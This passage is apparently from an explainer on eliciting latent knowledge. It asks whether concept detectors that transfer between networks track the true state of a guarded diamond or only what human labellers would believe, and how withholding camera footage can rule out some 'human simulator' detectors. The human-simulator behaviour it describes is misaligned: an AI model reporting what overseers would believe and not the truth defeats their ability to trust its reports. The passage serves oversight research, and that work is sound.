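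This agreement between networks is encouraging for anyone who hopes that human concepts have counterparts in a network, and the theorem on natural latents gives reason to expect it for concepts that leave many traces in the data. But the experiments compare networks with each other, and these networks all learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they organize it in similar ways. They could also agree about patterns that no human has named. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about "diamond" or "French" than about the concepts a future network might use to predict chemistry or markets.

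Successfully transferring a detector from one network to another doesn't show that it detects the right concept. Suppose researchers find a direction in one network that correctly identifies whether a diamond is safe in 99 percent of labelled examples, and the detector still scores 98 percent after they move it to a second network. The direction might still track only what people would believe about the diamond, and a good map between the networks would carry that across with the same scores.

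Researchers can check for this by withholding some evidence from the people who label the examples. The labellers might see footage from one camera while the researchers also watch a second. If the detector reports a theft that only the second camera recorded, it is not just predicting what the labellers believe. But it could still be predicting what someone with both cameras would believe, like ARC's more thorough observer, who knew all hundred flaws in the software. Each camera hidden from the labellers rules out only one more kind of human simulator, and only for thefts that the researchers themselves know how to detect.
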